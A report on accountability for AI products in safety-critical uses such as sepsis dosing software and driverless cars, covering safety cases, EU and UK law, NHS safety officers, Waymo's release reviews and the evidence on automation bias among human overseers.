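# Accountability for AI products in safety-critical use: named overseers, outside audit and limited trials

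## What has to be assured, and who is involved

An AI product is in safety-critical use when its failure can kill, injure or cause comparable harm. Examples include driverless cars and hospital software that recommends drug doses. The term describes the use, so it could apply to a language model that advises a paramedic but not to the same model drafting party invitations. Over decades, makers of reactors and aircraft have worked out with their regulators how to decide whether a machine is safe enough to switch on and who is accountable if it isn't. For AI products, the three most important safeguards are a named person who answers for the product, a check by someone other than its maker, and a limited first use. All three depend on a fourth, an audit of what the product does once people rely on it.

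### Hazard, risk and the safety case

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. For example, vasopressors, the drugs that intensive-care doctors use to raise a patient's blood pressure, are a hazard. Giving the maximum dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high is a hazardous event, which can lead to bleeding or a stroke. The risk depends on how likely that harm is and how severe it would be.

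Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, set out the order in which engineers deal with a hazard. Engineers first try to eliminate it, which here would mean software that never recommends vasopressors. If that would defeat the purpose, they reduce the risk, perhaps with a cap on the dose or an alarm that brings a nurse quickly. Some risk always remains, and a "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on lowering it. The British test is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. "Safe" in this field therefore means acceptably safe, as judged by the risk owner.

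Assurance means establishing, and showing to others, well-founded confidence that the risk is low enough. Its main tool is the safety case. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety guidance, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bad safety case that serves only as a rubber stamp.

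*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this system is acceptably safe in this ward". Evidence establishes the facts, through test results, field data or simulations. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

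A research system called the AI Clinician makes a convenient example. As Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe it, the system reads 48 features from a patient's electronic record and recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for each four-hour window. Its patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, compared its recommendations with what doctors had actually done, using records of past intensive-care stays. They then retrained it with a penalty for dangerous decisions. Laid out as a very short safety case, their work would run like this:

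- Claim: in treating sepsis, the retrained system recommends dangerous doses less often than doctors give them.
- Argument: the danger lies in gross overdosing or underdosing of the two treatments. Four scenarios, drawn from expert opinion and the medical literature, represent that danger. A system that lands in those scenarios less often than doctors did, with the same patients, is the safer of the two.
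- Evidence: across 984,269 data points, doctors' decisions fell into one of the four scenarios 21,489 times. The retrained system's recommendations did so 18,929 times, or 12% less often.

The safety argument can fail even if the numbers are right. One scenario is leaving low blood pressure more or less untreated. Doctors did this more often with patients who were otherwise fairly well, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. If so, some of the "dangerous" decisions were sound, and avoiding them is not evidence that the software is safer. The counts also come from the training data, in which the team had penalised exactly these decisions, so they show that the penalty worked but are weaker evidence about future patients. Any hazard beyond the four listed would not appear in the counts. Festor and colleagues call the approach necessary but not sufficient,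 and they had designed the original system as a proof of concept, not for use on wards as it stood. The main reason to write a safety case is that setting out the argument lets readers find such gaps.

### The parties

The developer (the "provider" in the EU's AI Act) is the organisation that builds the AI product and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or the operator of a fleet of cars. The developer knows how the product was built and where it failed in testing, while the deployer decides who uses it, on whom, and under what pressure of work, so each knows things that the other does not. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that both should be accountable. It wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses,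 and deployers to report back on actual effects. A deployer that trains a model further on its own data becomes a developer too.

England's health service has one safety standard for manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the care organisations that deploy it, DCB0160, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England is reviewing both, partly because it thinks they do not deal adequately with the risks of AI.

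Within these organisations, two roles are easy to confuse. The overseer is the individual who watches the product at work and can correct or stop it, such as a safety driver or a doctor who approves a dose. The accountable person is the named individual who must answer for the product's safety and can suffer consequences if a duty is not met. The law sometimes spells out that duty. One person may hold both roles, but the accountable person is often a manager who never sees the product running. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, from oversight, which covers governance and after-the-fact review. They note that oversight can prevent harm only if some means of control is available. An overseer who sees an error on a screen therefore also needs a working way to stop it.

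An outside assessor is independent of the developer and deployer and examines the product, the evidence about it or its use. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the product, which an assessor may lack. The people exposed to the risk are also involved, whether or not they consented. Unlike a patient who has agreed to treatment, a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless car has not agreed to anything.

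The developer also relies on other parties, including suppliers of training data, volunteers who write open-source code, and cloud companies. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) apply to them the political theorist Dennis Thompson's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

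Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" means several things. In an invented case, a hospital uses a descendant of the AI Clinician. An ambulance crew give a woman with sepsis two litres of fluid on the way there, but nobody enters this in her electronic record. The software therefore treats her as short of fluid and recommends more. A doctor with eleven other patients approves the recommendation, her lungs fill with fluid, and she spends two weeks on a ventilator. Habli and colleagues warned that gaps in the electronic record could lead the AI Clinician itself to recommend fluid for a patient whom any doctor could see was waterlogged.

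Being responsible means having a task. The admitting nurse had to record what the ambulance crew had given. The doctor had to check the recommendation against the patient's condition, the hospital had to get ambulance data into its records, and the developer had to allow for incomplete records. The software also had a task, but only in a limited sense. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person.

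Accountability is having to answer for what happened. Someone must explain to the family, and perhaps to a regulator, why the hospital let software recommend fluid from incomplete records, and what it has changed since. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose AI principles many countries have endorsed, describes accountability similarly in *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*: accountable people can give reasons for their decisions, and after a bad outcome they act to get a better one next time. The accountable person may have been asleep at home while the fluid ran, but they must still answer for the hospital's arrangements for using the software, rather than for the dose itself.

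Liability means having to pay compensation or take a punishment. To win a negligence claim in a common-law country such as England or the United States, the patient would have to show that someone owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury within the scope of that duty. If the doctor was negligent, the hospital could be liable as the doctor's employer. The developer might face a claim for a defective product, and under strict product liability the patient would not have to prove carelessness. A criminal conviction usually requires a guilty act together with intention, recklessness or knowledge, and there is no sign of that in the story.

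Causing the harm is a separate matter. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The missing entry was a cause by that test, and so were the doctor's approval and the developer's reliance on the record. In their scheme, causing harm is necessary for liability but far from sufficient. Usage of these terms varies. Habli and colleagues treat moral responsibility and moral accountability as the same thing, and the OECD notes that the words differ in meaning between languages.

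### Why learned products are hard to assure

In traditional assurance, engineers specify what a system should do and show that it does it. They also list the ways it could fail and show that they have dealt with each. This works well for aircraft software because the same inputs give the same outputs, and certified software stays fixed until the next formal change. A machine-learned product gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer, which weakens both methods.

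Nobody can write down in full what correct behaviour is. Ryan and colleagues give a sample requirement: "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions". Any driver understands it, but it doesn't define typical weather and leaves unclear whether a sign half hidden by a branch counts. Developers use machine learning for such tasks because they cannot state the rules, so they have no complete specification to test against. Burton, Habli and Lawton (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, call this the "semantic gap". In sepsis the gap is medical as well as technical, since doctors still disagree about the balance of fluids and vasopressors, and Festor and colleagues had no agreed threshold for low blood pressure to use in their tests. The gap is wider still for large general-purpose models because, as Lee and colleagues point out, developers find out what these models can do after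 training them.

Performance also depends on the setting. The wording of the instructions, the documents a model can search and the tools it can operate all affect what it does, so changing any of them can change the risk even if the model stays the same. Good results in one hospital are mainly evidence about that hospital. Habli and colleagues argue that once a doctor has to approve each recommendation, the doctor is part of the system whose safety is in question, and nobody can assure the software in isolation. Introducing the software may also change how the ward works and invalidate assumptions in the safety case. A safety claim therefore needs a stated operating scope, the conditions under which the product may run.

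Many applications run on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice, after which the safety case may no longer describe the product in use. Some updates matter more than others. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes between replacing a component with one that still works with the agreed interface, which may need only a local re-check, and changing the boundaries between components, which can invalidate several downstream claims. The conditions of use can also change when the software has not. If this winter's patients differ from those in the test data, the product may still be safe, but the figures used to set its alarms may no longer hold.

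Feakins and colleagues think less of this is new than AI developers suppose. They accept that mathematical proof will probably struggle with large neural networks, but they object that work on safety cases for the most capable AI models uses the name and leaves out most of the method. They say developers test a finished model, find nothing wrong and present that as the case for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Leaving a safety case unrevised was also bad practice long before AI, since the Ministry of Defence expects a case to begin when a project is still a concept and to stay under review in service.

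Lee and colleagues expect safety arguments for AI to rely more on what a system does and less on its design. Developers should still record why they chose their training data and safeguards. But those choices explain far less of a learned product's behaviour than an engine's drawings explain of an engine's, so even a careful developer's safety argument depends more on testing and on experience in use, which in safety-critical settings involves real patients and real traffic.

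Someone has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to release the product. Who is accountable for that decision, and can they change anything if it goes wrong? Who checks the developer's account of its own product, and when is that account not enough? How many patients or miles of road should anyone put at risk while they still know little about the product? What problems will the tests miss, and will anyone monitor the product in use to find them?

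## What it means to name an accountable person

Companies and regulators often promise that a named human will be accountable for an AI product, but several people could fill that role. In the invented hospital case, the doctor who approved the extra fluid was the overseer. A safety officer had signed the risk file, which lists what could go wrong with the software and what the hospital has done about it. The medical director had approved the software for use on the wards. A fourth person, perhaps the developer's head of regulatory affairs, answers for the truth of what the company told the regulator.

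These four people have different powers. The doctor can refuse a dose but can't take the software off the ward. The medical director can, but may not hear about a near miss for weeks. The safety officer probably knows the hazards best but may have no say over what the hospital buys. The head of regulatory affairs can correct a false report, but the correction helps the next patient only if somebody acts on it. An organisation that has promised to name somebody can therefore keep its promise by naming the person least able to change anything.

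### Six conditions

Naming an accountable person makes a practical difference only if that person has a defined duty, narrow enough for an outsider to tell whether they met it. For example, the duty might be to review every reported overdose within two working days and decide whether the software stays on. "Responsible for AI safety" is too vague. The person also needs authority to stop the product or restrict its use without asking permission from a colleague who would lose money by it. They need information, including incident reports and notice of software updates, and the competence to understand it. For software that recommends vasopressors, they need to know some medicine and some statistics, and seniority is no substitute. They should have agreed to take the role. If they neglect the duty, they must face a consequence, such as dismissal, loss of professional registration or imprisonment.

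The named person's consent matters mostly for practical reasons. Someone who can refuse the role can ask for access to the logs and direct contact with the board before accepting it. If three qualified people refuse, the board also has reason to suspect a problem with the product.

Penalising someone who lacks authority or information makes them a scapegoat, while giving someone authority without personal consequences is ordinary management. Large organisations will rarely find all six conditions in one person, because the specialist understands the hazards and the executive controls the money. They can split the role, with the specialist recommending and the executive deciding. This works only if the specialist's objections reach the executive unedited and the executive answers them in writing.

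### The EU AI Act and the overseer

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with the overseer, and it divides the work of oversight between developer and deployer. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The developer also has to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. According to *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the system should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

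Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that gave the job to a junior doctor with no power to reject the software's recommendations would be in breach. If a deployer has reason to think that the system puts people at risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities.

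Formally, the overseer therefore has a duty, authority, information and competence, but whether such a person catches errors in practice is an empirical question. The Act has no rule on the overseer's consent, and its fines apply to "operators", a term that covers developers, deployers, importers and distributors. The Act requires less of people higher up the organisation. The developer must set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, and someone must sign, on the company's behalf, the declaration that the product conforms to the Act, giving their name and function. The Act sets no personal penalty for the signatory, although national law might.

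Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were running late. There are now two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists in Annex III, which include triage of emergency patients.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that recommends sepsis treatment would normally belong here.

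A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Some products remain under the law of their own sector. Cars and aircraft were always in this group, and the 2026 amendments moved machinery into it. The Act applies to these products indirectly, through requirements that officials write into the sector's rules. In aviation, the European Union requires officials to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act when they write rules on AI safety components. For machinery, the European Commission must write requirements that reflect Section 2 and four other articles, to apply by 2 August 2028. Section 2 includes Article 14, so the maker of a factory robot will have to make oversight possible.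 But Article 26 is in Section 3 and is not one of the four, so nothing in the amendments obliges the Commission to require the factory to appoint a competent person with authority to oversee the robot. General workplace-safety law may fill some of this gap, but the maker's duty and the factory's duty were designed to work together.

The amendments also weakened the general duty of developers and deployers to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still covers overseers' competence, so the change matters more for the people around them, including the managers who choose them.

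Developers also have some influence over whether the high-risk duties apply. Under the amended definition, an AI system performs a safety function if the developer intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for convenience or efficiency does not count, which could tempt a company to understate its product's role in safety. However, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

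### The UK's nominated individual

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, so there is no overseer to name. Instead, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will normally be a company, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. The entity must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. Where a vehicle needs nobody on board to take over, the government can also license an operator, who must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The two roles resemble those of developer and deployer, although one company could hold both.

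A company cannot be imprisoned, so the Act also allows individuals to be held liable. Section 15 lets the government require each company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information the company gives the Secretary of State. The individual must consent, and the rules must set out when a nomination ends. Under section 26, if the company commits one of the Act's information offences, the nominated individual commits it too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The company has a similar defence, but the court must ignore it when deciding whether the individual is liable, so in principle the individual could be convicted even if the company's defence succeeded.

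The maximum prison terms are long:

| Offence | Maximum term |
|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a formal demand for information or an interview, or answering it falsely | 2 years |
| Giving false or misleading safety information, or failing to provide it when required | 5 years |
| The five-year offence, where the missing or false information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

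Section 26 mentions only the first two offences, but on the wording of section 25, a nominee who is guilty of the second appears to be liable for the third as well. Senior managers are better protected, because under section 27 they commit an offence only if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it. A chief executive is therefore not liable for mere carelessness, though a nominee can be.

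Compared with the EU's overseer, the nominee has a real choice about taking the role and a great deal to lose. The nominee's duty is also precise, but it concerns only information. Suppose a company truthfully tells the regulator that its cars detect objects poorly in low sun, the regulator lets the service continue, and a car hits a cyclist at dusk. The nominee has committed no offence under these sections. Only the company and the Secretary of State can take the cars off the road, and the Secretary of State can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while making enquiries.

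There is a good case for this design, because a regulator can't make sound decisions on false information and a company has a motive to hide a bad test result. The due-diligence defence also gives nominees a reason to demand access to test results before agreeing to serve. I expect the design to improve reporting, because people check documents more carefully when they could go to prison over them. It does less to give nominees authority, because a nominee who discovers that the cars are dangerous can make sure the regulator knows but has no power under section 15 to do more.

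None of these provisions is in force yet. All of Part 1 of the UK Parliament's Act, which contains them, was still awaiting a start date as of 11 June 2026. The government also can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In October 2026 the trade association techUK described that approval as still to come in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the government's target for the full scheme.

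Other parts of the Act are already in force. Since 1 January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), reports that permits for automated taxi and bus services became available on 15 May 2026. A week later the government invited companies to apply for a pilot scheme and expected the first passengers before the end of the year. Passengers may therefore ride in self-driving taxis before any individual can be held liable under section 26.

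### The NHS clinical safety officer

England's standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require the manufacturer and the care organisation each to appoint a clinical safety officer. This officer is a registered clinician trained in risk management who reviews and approves the safety documents. A hospital that installs a company's software therefore relies on two officers, its own and the company's. The current versions of the standards, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018.

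Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for software suppliers, the supplier must provide a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log that are good enough for the deploying organisation to make its own informed assessment. A newer version calls for a log that follows each hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. With these documents, the hospital's officer should be able to see which hazards the developer identified and what it did about them.

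This role has the clearest competence requirement of those discussed here, but its authority is limited. An officer can refuse to approve a safety case, but senior managers usually decide whether to buy the software and when to withdraw it. An officer who signs something they should have questioned could lose their professional registration, though that penalty would come from the clinician's professional regulator rather than the software standards.

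The organisations themselves face little pressure. Health and care bodies must only "have regard to" the current standards, a weaker duty than having to comply. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind care organisations and, since February 2026, IT suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers. Every group wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and participants consistently said the existing means of enforcement were insufficient. They also wanted stronger requirements for monitoring after installation. A public consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

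### How Waymo approves a release

None of these rules specifies who inside a company decides that a product is ready. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes this decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes three tiers of people who review each new release of the driving system.

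At the lowest level, each method of assessing safety has a formal owner. One person might own the tests of how well the car avoids collisions that other drivers start, and another the predicted rate of collisions per million miles. The twelve criteria also include cybersecurity, obedience to traffic rules and behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists. For each release, the owners write and present reports. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then makes the decision and "retains accountability" for the whole process. The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

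The board can approve a release, reject it, or approve it with limits. It can exclude dense fog from the operating scope, introduce the release gradually across the fleet, cap the total mileage, and allow more of those miles in cities where the company has more experience. Staff then monitor whether the cars perform as predicted. The UK's nominee lacks the board's authority. Board members also receive the technical evidence and can question the experts directly.

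Personal accountability is harder to find. The final tier is a board, and Favarò and colleagues do not name its members, explain how it settles disagreements or describe what happens to anyone who approves a bad release. A group may well make the better decision, since no individual understands sensors, cybersecurity and crash statistics equally well, but each member can easily rely on the others. A company could keep the board and require one member to sign each approval and attach their reasons and any dissent.

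The criteria also leave a lot to judgment. The paper sets no numerical targets, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. The board combines the twelve results qualitatively, although the company says that a single event has been enough to block a release in the past. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how a company should show that it is ready. Some flexibility is reasonable when the evidence is so varied, but an outsider would struggle to show that the board had breached its duty, because the published procedure doesn't specify which results require a refusal.

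Waymo has people whose job is to challenge the process. Certified safety experts who did not design the assessment methods write the safety case, and another reviewer checks it for bias. All of them work inside the company.

### An allocation of duties for one hospital

The gaps between organisations are easiest to see in writing. Suppose the invented hospital and the developer of its sepsis software agree on the following page before the software goes live.

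| Duty | Developer | Hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify hazards and controls | Clinical safety officer keeps the hazard log | Clinical safety officer adapts it to the wards | Each relies on the other to deal with incomplete records |
| Approve use | Chief medical officer approves each version | Medical director approves the first installation | Nobody at the hospital approves later updates |
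| Check each dose | No role | Duty doctor | The doctor can't see fluids given in the ambulance |
| Stop the software | Support manager can switch it off at every hospital | Medical director can withdraw it from the wards | Nobody on the ward at night can switch it off |
| Learn from use | Product safety manager reviews complaints | Ward manager reviews incidents | Nobody reviews the doses that doctors rejected |
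| Inform the regulator | Head of regulatory affairs | Clinical safety officer | Nobody looks for patterns across hospitals |

Every row has at least one responsible person, but the woman with sepsis still comes to harm. The developer's safety officer knew that records might omit fluid. The control in the log was "clinician to confirm fluid history before approving", and the officer closed the hazard on that basis. The hospital's safety officer saw that the entry listed a control and accepted it. Neither asked how a doctor with eleven other patients would confirm a history that the ambulance crew had written on paper. Both officers did roughly what their jobs required, but they left the hazard to a doctor who had never agreed to manage it and lacked the information to do so.

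To close this gap, the two officers could agree that whoever is responsible for a hazard stays responsible until the other accepts it in writing and shows that the control works. The hospital's officer would then have to watch a few admissions, and would quickly find that the ambulance notes never reached the software. The developer could make the software withhold fluid recommendations until someone entered the total fluid given in the ambulance. This would take nurses some time, and a hurried nurse might enter zero, so someone would also have to check the entries.

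Updates need a different remedy, since the medical director approved only one version. The contract could require the developer to notify the hospital of every update and list the hazards it affects. It could also let the hospital keep the old version until its safety officer has reviewed the new one. Developers can fairly object that an update may fix a dangerous fault, and that delaying it leaves patients exposed. The contract could allow urgent fixes to be installed at once if the developer's chief medical officer personally declares them urgent and explains why.

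The night-time gap is the easiest to close. The hospital can authorise the senior doctor on duty to switch the software off for the whole ward without calling anyone first, and it can train staff to treat sepsis without the software. The medical director would decide the next morning whether to switch it back on.

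## Whether an overseer can control the product

A hospital can follow every rule about oversight and still have an overseer who stops nothing. An inspector visiting the invented hospital would have found a qualified, trained doctor who had a working reject button and checked every dose, yet the extra fluid still got through.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

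- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what results from it.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on that action and carry it out, which requires staying attentive and being free to act.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving reasonable weight to the other interests involved.

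The doctor in the hospital case had the power to reject the dose and presumably wanted the patient to recover, but didn't know about the fluid given in the ambulance. In other workplaces, the overseer lacks that kind of power. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or interventions that colleagues routinely disregard.

How much power or knowledge an overseer needs depends on the product. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone checking an AI's assessment of university applicants may only need to be able to disregard it. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold open. That is sensible in a definition, but a hospital can't tell from the definition alone whether its overseers qualify. They also argue that power, knowledge and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If so, an overseer who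 lacks one of them is not morally responsible for failing to prevent harm, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility.

### How overseers lose control

Some products act too fast for anyone to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injector pumps, which engineers control by setting limits in advance. They also warn about jobs in which a person only approves decisions the system has already made. Such a person provides "a veneer of human oversight", because nobody designed the process to use their judgment.

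Heavy workloads have a similar effect. At the AI Clinician's rate of one recommendation per patient every four hours, a doctor with twelve patients would receive 36 in a twelve-hour shift. If checking a patient's history properly takes ten minutes, the checks alone would take six hours. The doctor will skip most of them, and the hospital in effect made that choice when it set the staffing level.

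Automation bias affects what the overseer knows. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with a reliable system, because people reasonably attend to other tasks when the machine is nearly always right. After a long period without trouble, this can become what psychologists call "learned carelessness". Seeing the machine's answer first also draws people towards evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is to have overseers reach their own view before seeing the output, but this takes longer and makes people less willing to use the system.

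Watching a product that rarely fails is dull, and most people's minds wander, as with the safety driver who was looking away from the road before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Tiredness makes this worse. Good intentions suffer when overseers have another duty that conflicts with oversight, as when a doctor's managers also measure how quickly patients leave the ward. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if only rejections require a written report, a busy doctor has a reason to approve. A hospital could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of approvals. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely, though no design can rule out bad ones.

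Overseers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the product. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Something else may also have changed between the two periods. If the effect is real, it matters most when the software fails and staff have to work without it.

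### What experiments have found

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them a category for each, supposedly suggested by an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. Inexperienced radiologists picked the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell even among very experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%.

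Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% when it raised a false alarm. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. One possible reason for the difference from mammography is that a marking on a blood vessel shows an expert exactly where to look, while a suggested category gives no reasons to check. But each group supplied only 30 readings per condition, too few to conclude that experts are immune.

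*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found a benefit from seniority. Among 20 trainee radiologists judging written descriptions of breast cases, the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high in the more advanced group as in the junior group. This sample was also small, and the trainees did not view any images.

Training doctors in AI seems to protect them from automation bias less than experience of the medical task does. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of this bias in doctors using ChatGPT-4o. The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Some received flawed advice and others sound advice. According to Sánchez, the flawed advice still misled them. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for may therefore not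 be enough to stop a doctor from approving the wrong dose.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to outperform the human alone when the human was the stronger of the two, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Goh, Gallo and colleagues found something similar in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial of 50 doctors. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, so the overseer will be the weaker diagnostician in more and more tasks. Overseers may still be useful because they can have information the model lacks, such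 as what happened in the ambulance, but it is no longer safe to assume that adding a human improves decisions.

People and AI have also worked well together in large trials. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI sorted scans by risk, and radiologists generally read the lower-risk ones once and the highest-risk ones twice. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), which suggests that the reduced reading did not cause more misses. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, software that highlighted possible growths on the live image raised the adenoma detection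 rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

It probably helped that the radiologists in these trials had more time for the scans that needed it, and that the colonoscopists could check a highlighted spot by looking at it. The researchers also measured different things. MASAI counted results across all women, for most of whom the AI was presumably right, whereas Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which it was wrong. The same radiologist might therefore find more cancers overall with AI and still miss most of those that the AI overlooks. A trial like MASAI can justify using the AI with its readers, but it cannot show that they would catch the AI's mistakes, and a safety case that lists them as a safeguard needs evidence of that.

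### An overseer with 1,000 outputs

Suppose the sepsis software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are dangerously wrong. An overseer's performance depends on the share of wrong recommendations they reject (the detection rate) and the share of good recommendations they reject (the false alarm rate). The rates below are invented.

| Overseer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
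|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Hurried | 50% | 1% | 5 | 10 | 98.5% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 90.0% |
| Expert with enough time | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10 | 98.9% |

The last column shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. Someone who approves everything without reading it catches no errors, yet makes the right decision 99% of the time, slightly more often than the expert. A manager who ranked staff by how often they were right would put that person above the expert.

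The suspicious overseer catches four more errors than the hurried one but rejects 89 more good recommendations, or about 22 for each extra error caught. This is worthwhile if a rejection means that a patient waits five minutes while a colleague takes a second look, but it may not be if treatment for sepsis starts an hour late. The table may also overstate the benefit of catching errors, because it assumes that a caught error does no harm, and a doctor who rejects a bad dose could replace it with another bad one.

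Careful review also takes time. At one minute per recommendation, 1,000 reviews take about 17 hours. If the expert needs five minutes for each, they take 83 hours, or more than nine hours for each error caught. A hospital that can't spare those hours could use a second program to select the 200 riskiest recommendations, which the expert could review at five minutes each in the original 17 hours. If the selection contained nine of the ten errors and the expert caught 80% of them, about seven errors would be stopped, compared with five if a hurried overseer reviewed all 1,000 recommendations. The tenth error would reach the patient with no human check, so the hospital would have to test the selection program as carefully as it tests the doctors.

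A better product makes the overseer's task harder in one respect. If only one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, the suspicious overseer would reject about 100 good ones for every error the product made. Colleagues would complain, and the overseer would soon learn to approve. The product would still be safer than before, because it would make nine fewer errors per 1,000 recommendations, but the hospital should expect less protection from the overseer.

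### Remote assistance for driverless cars

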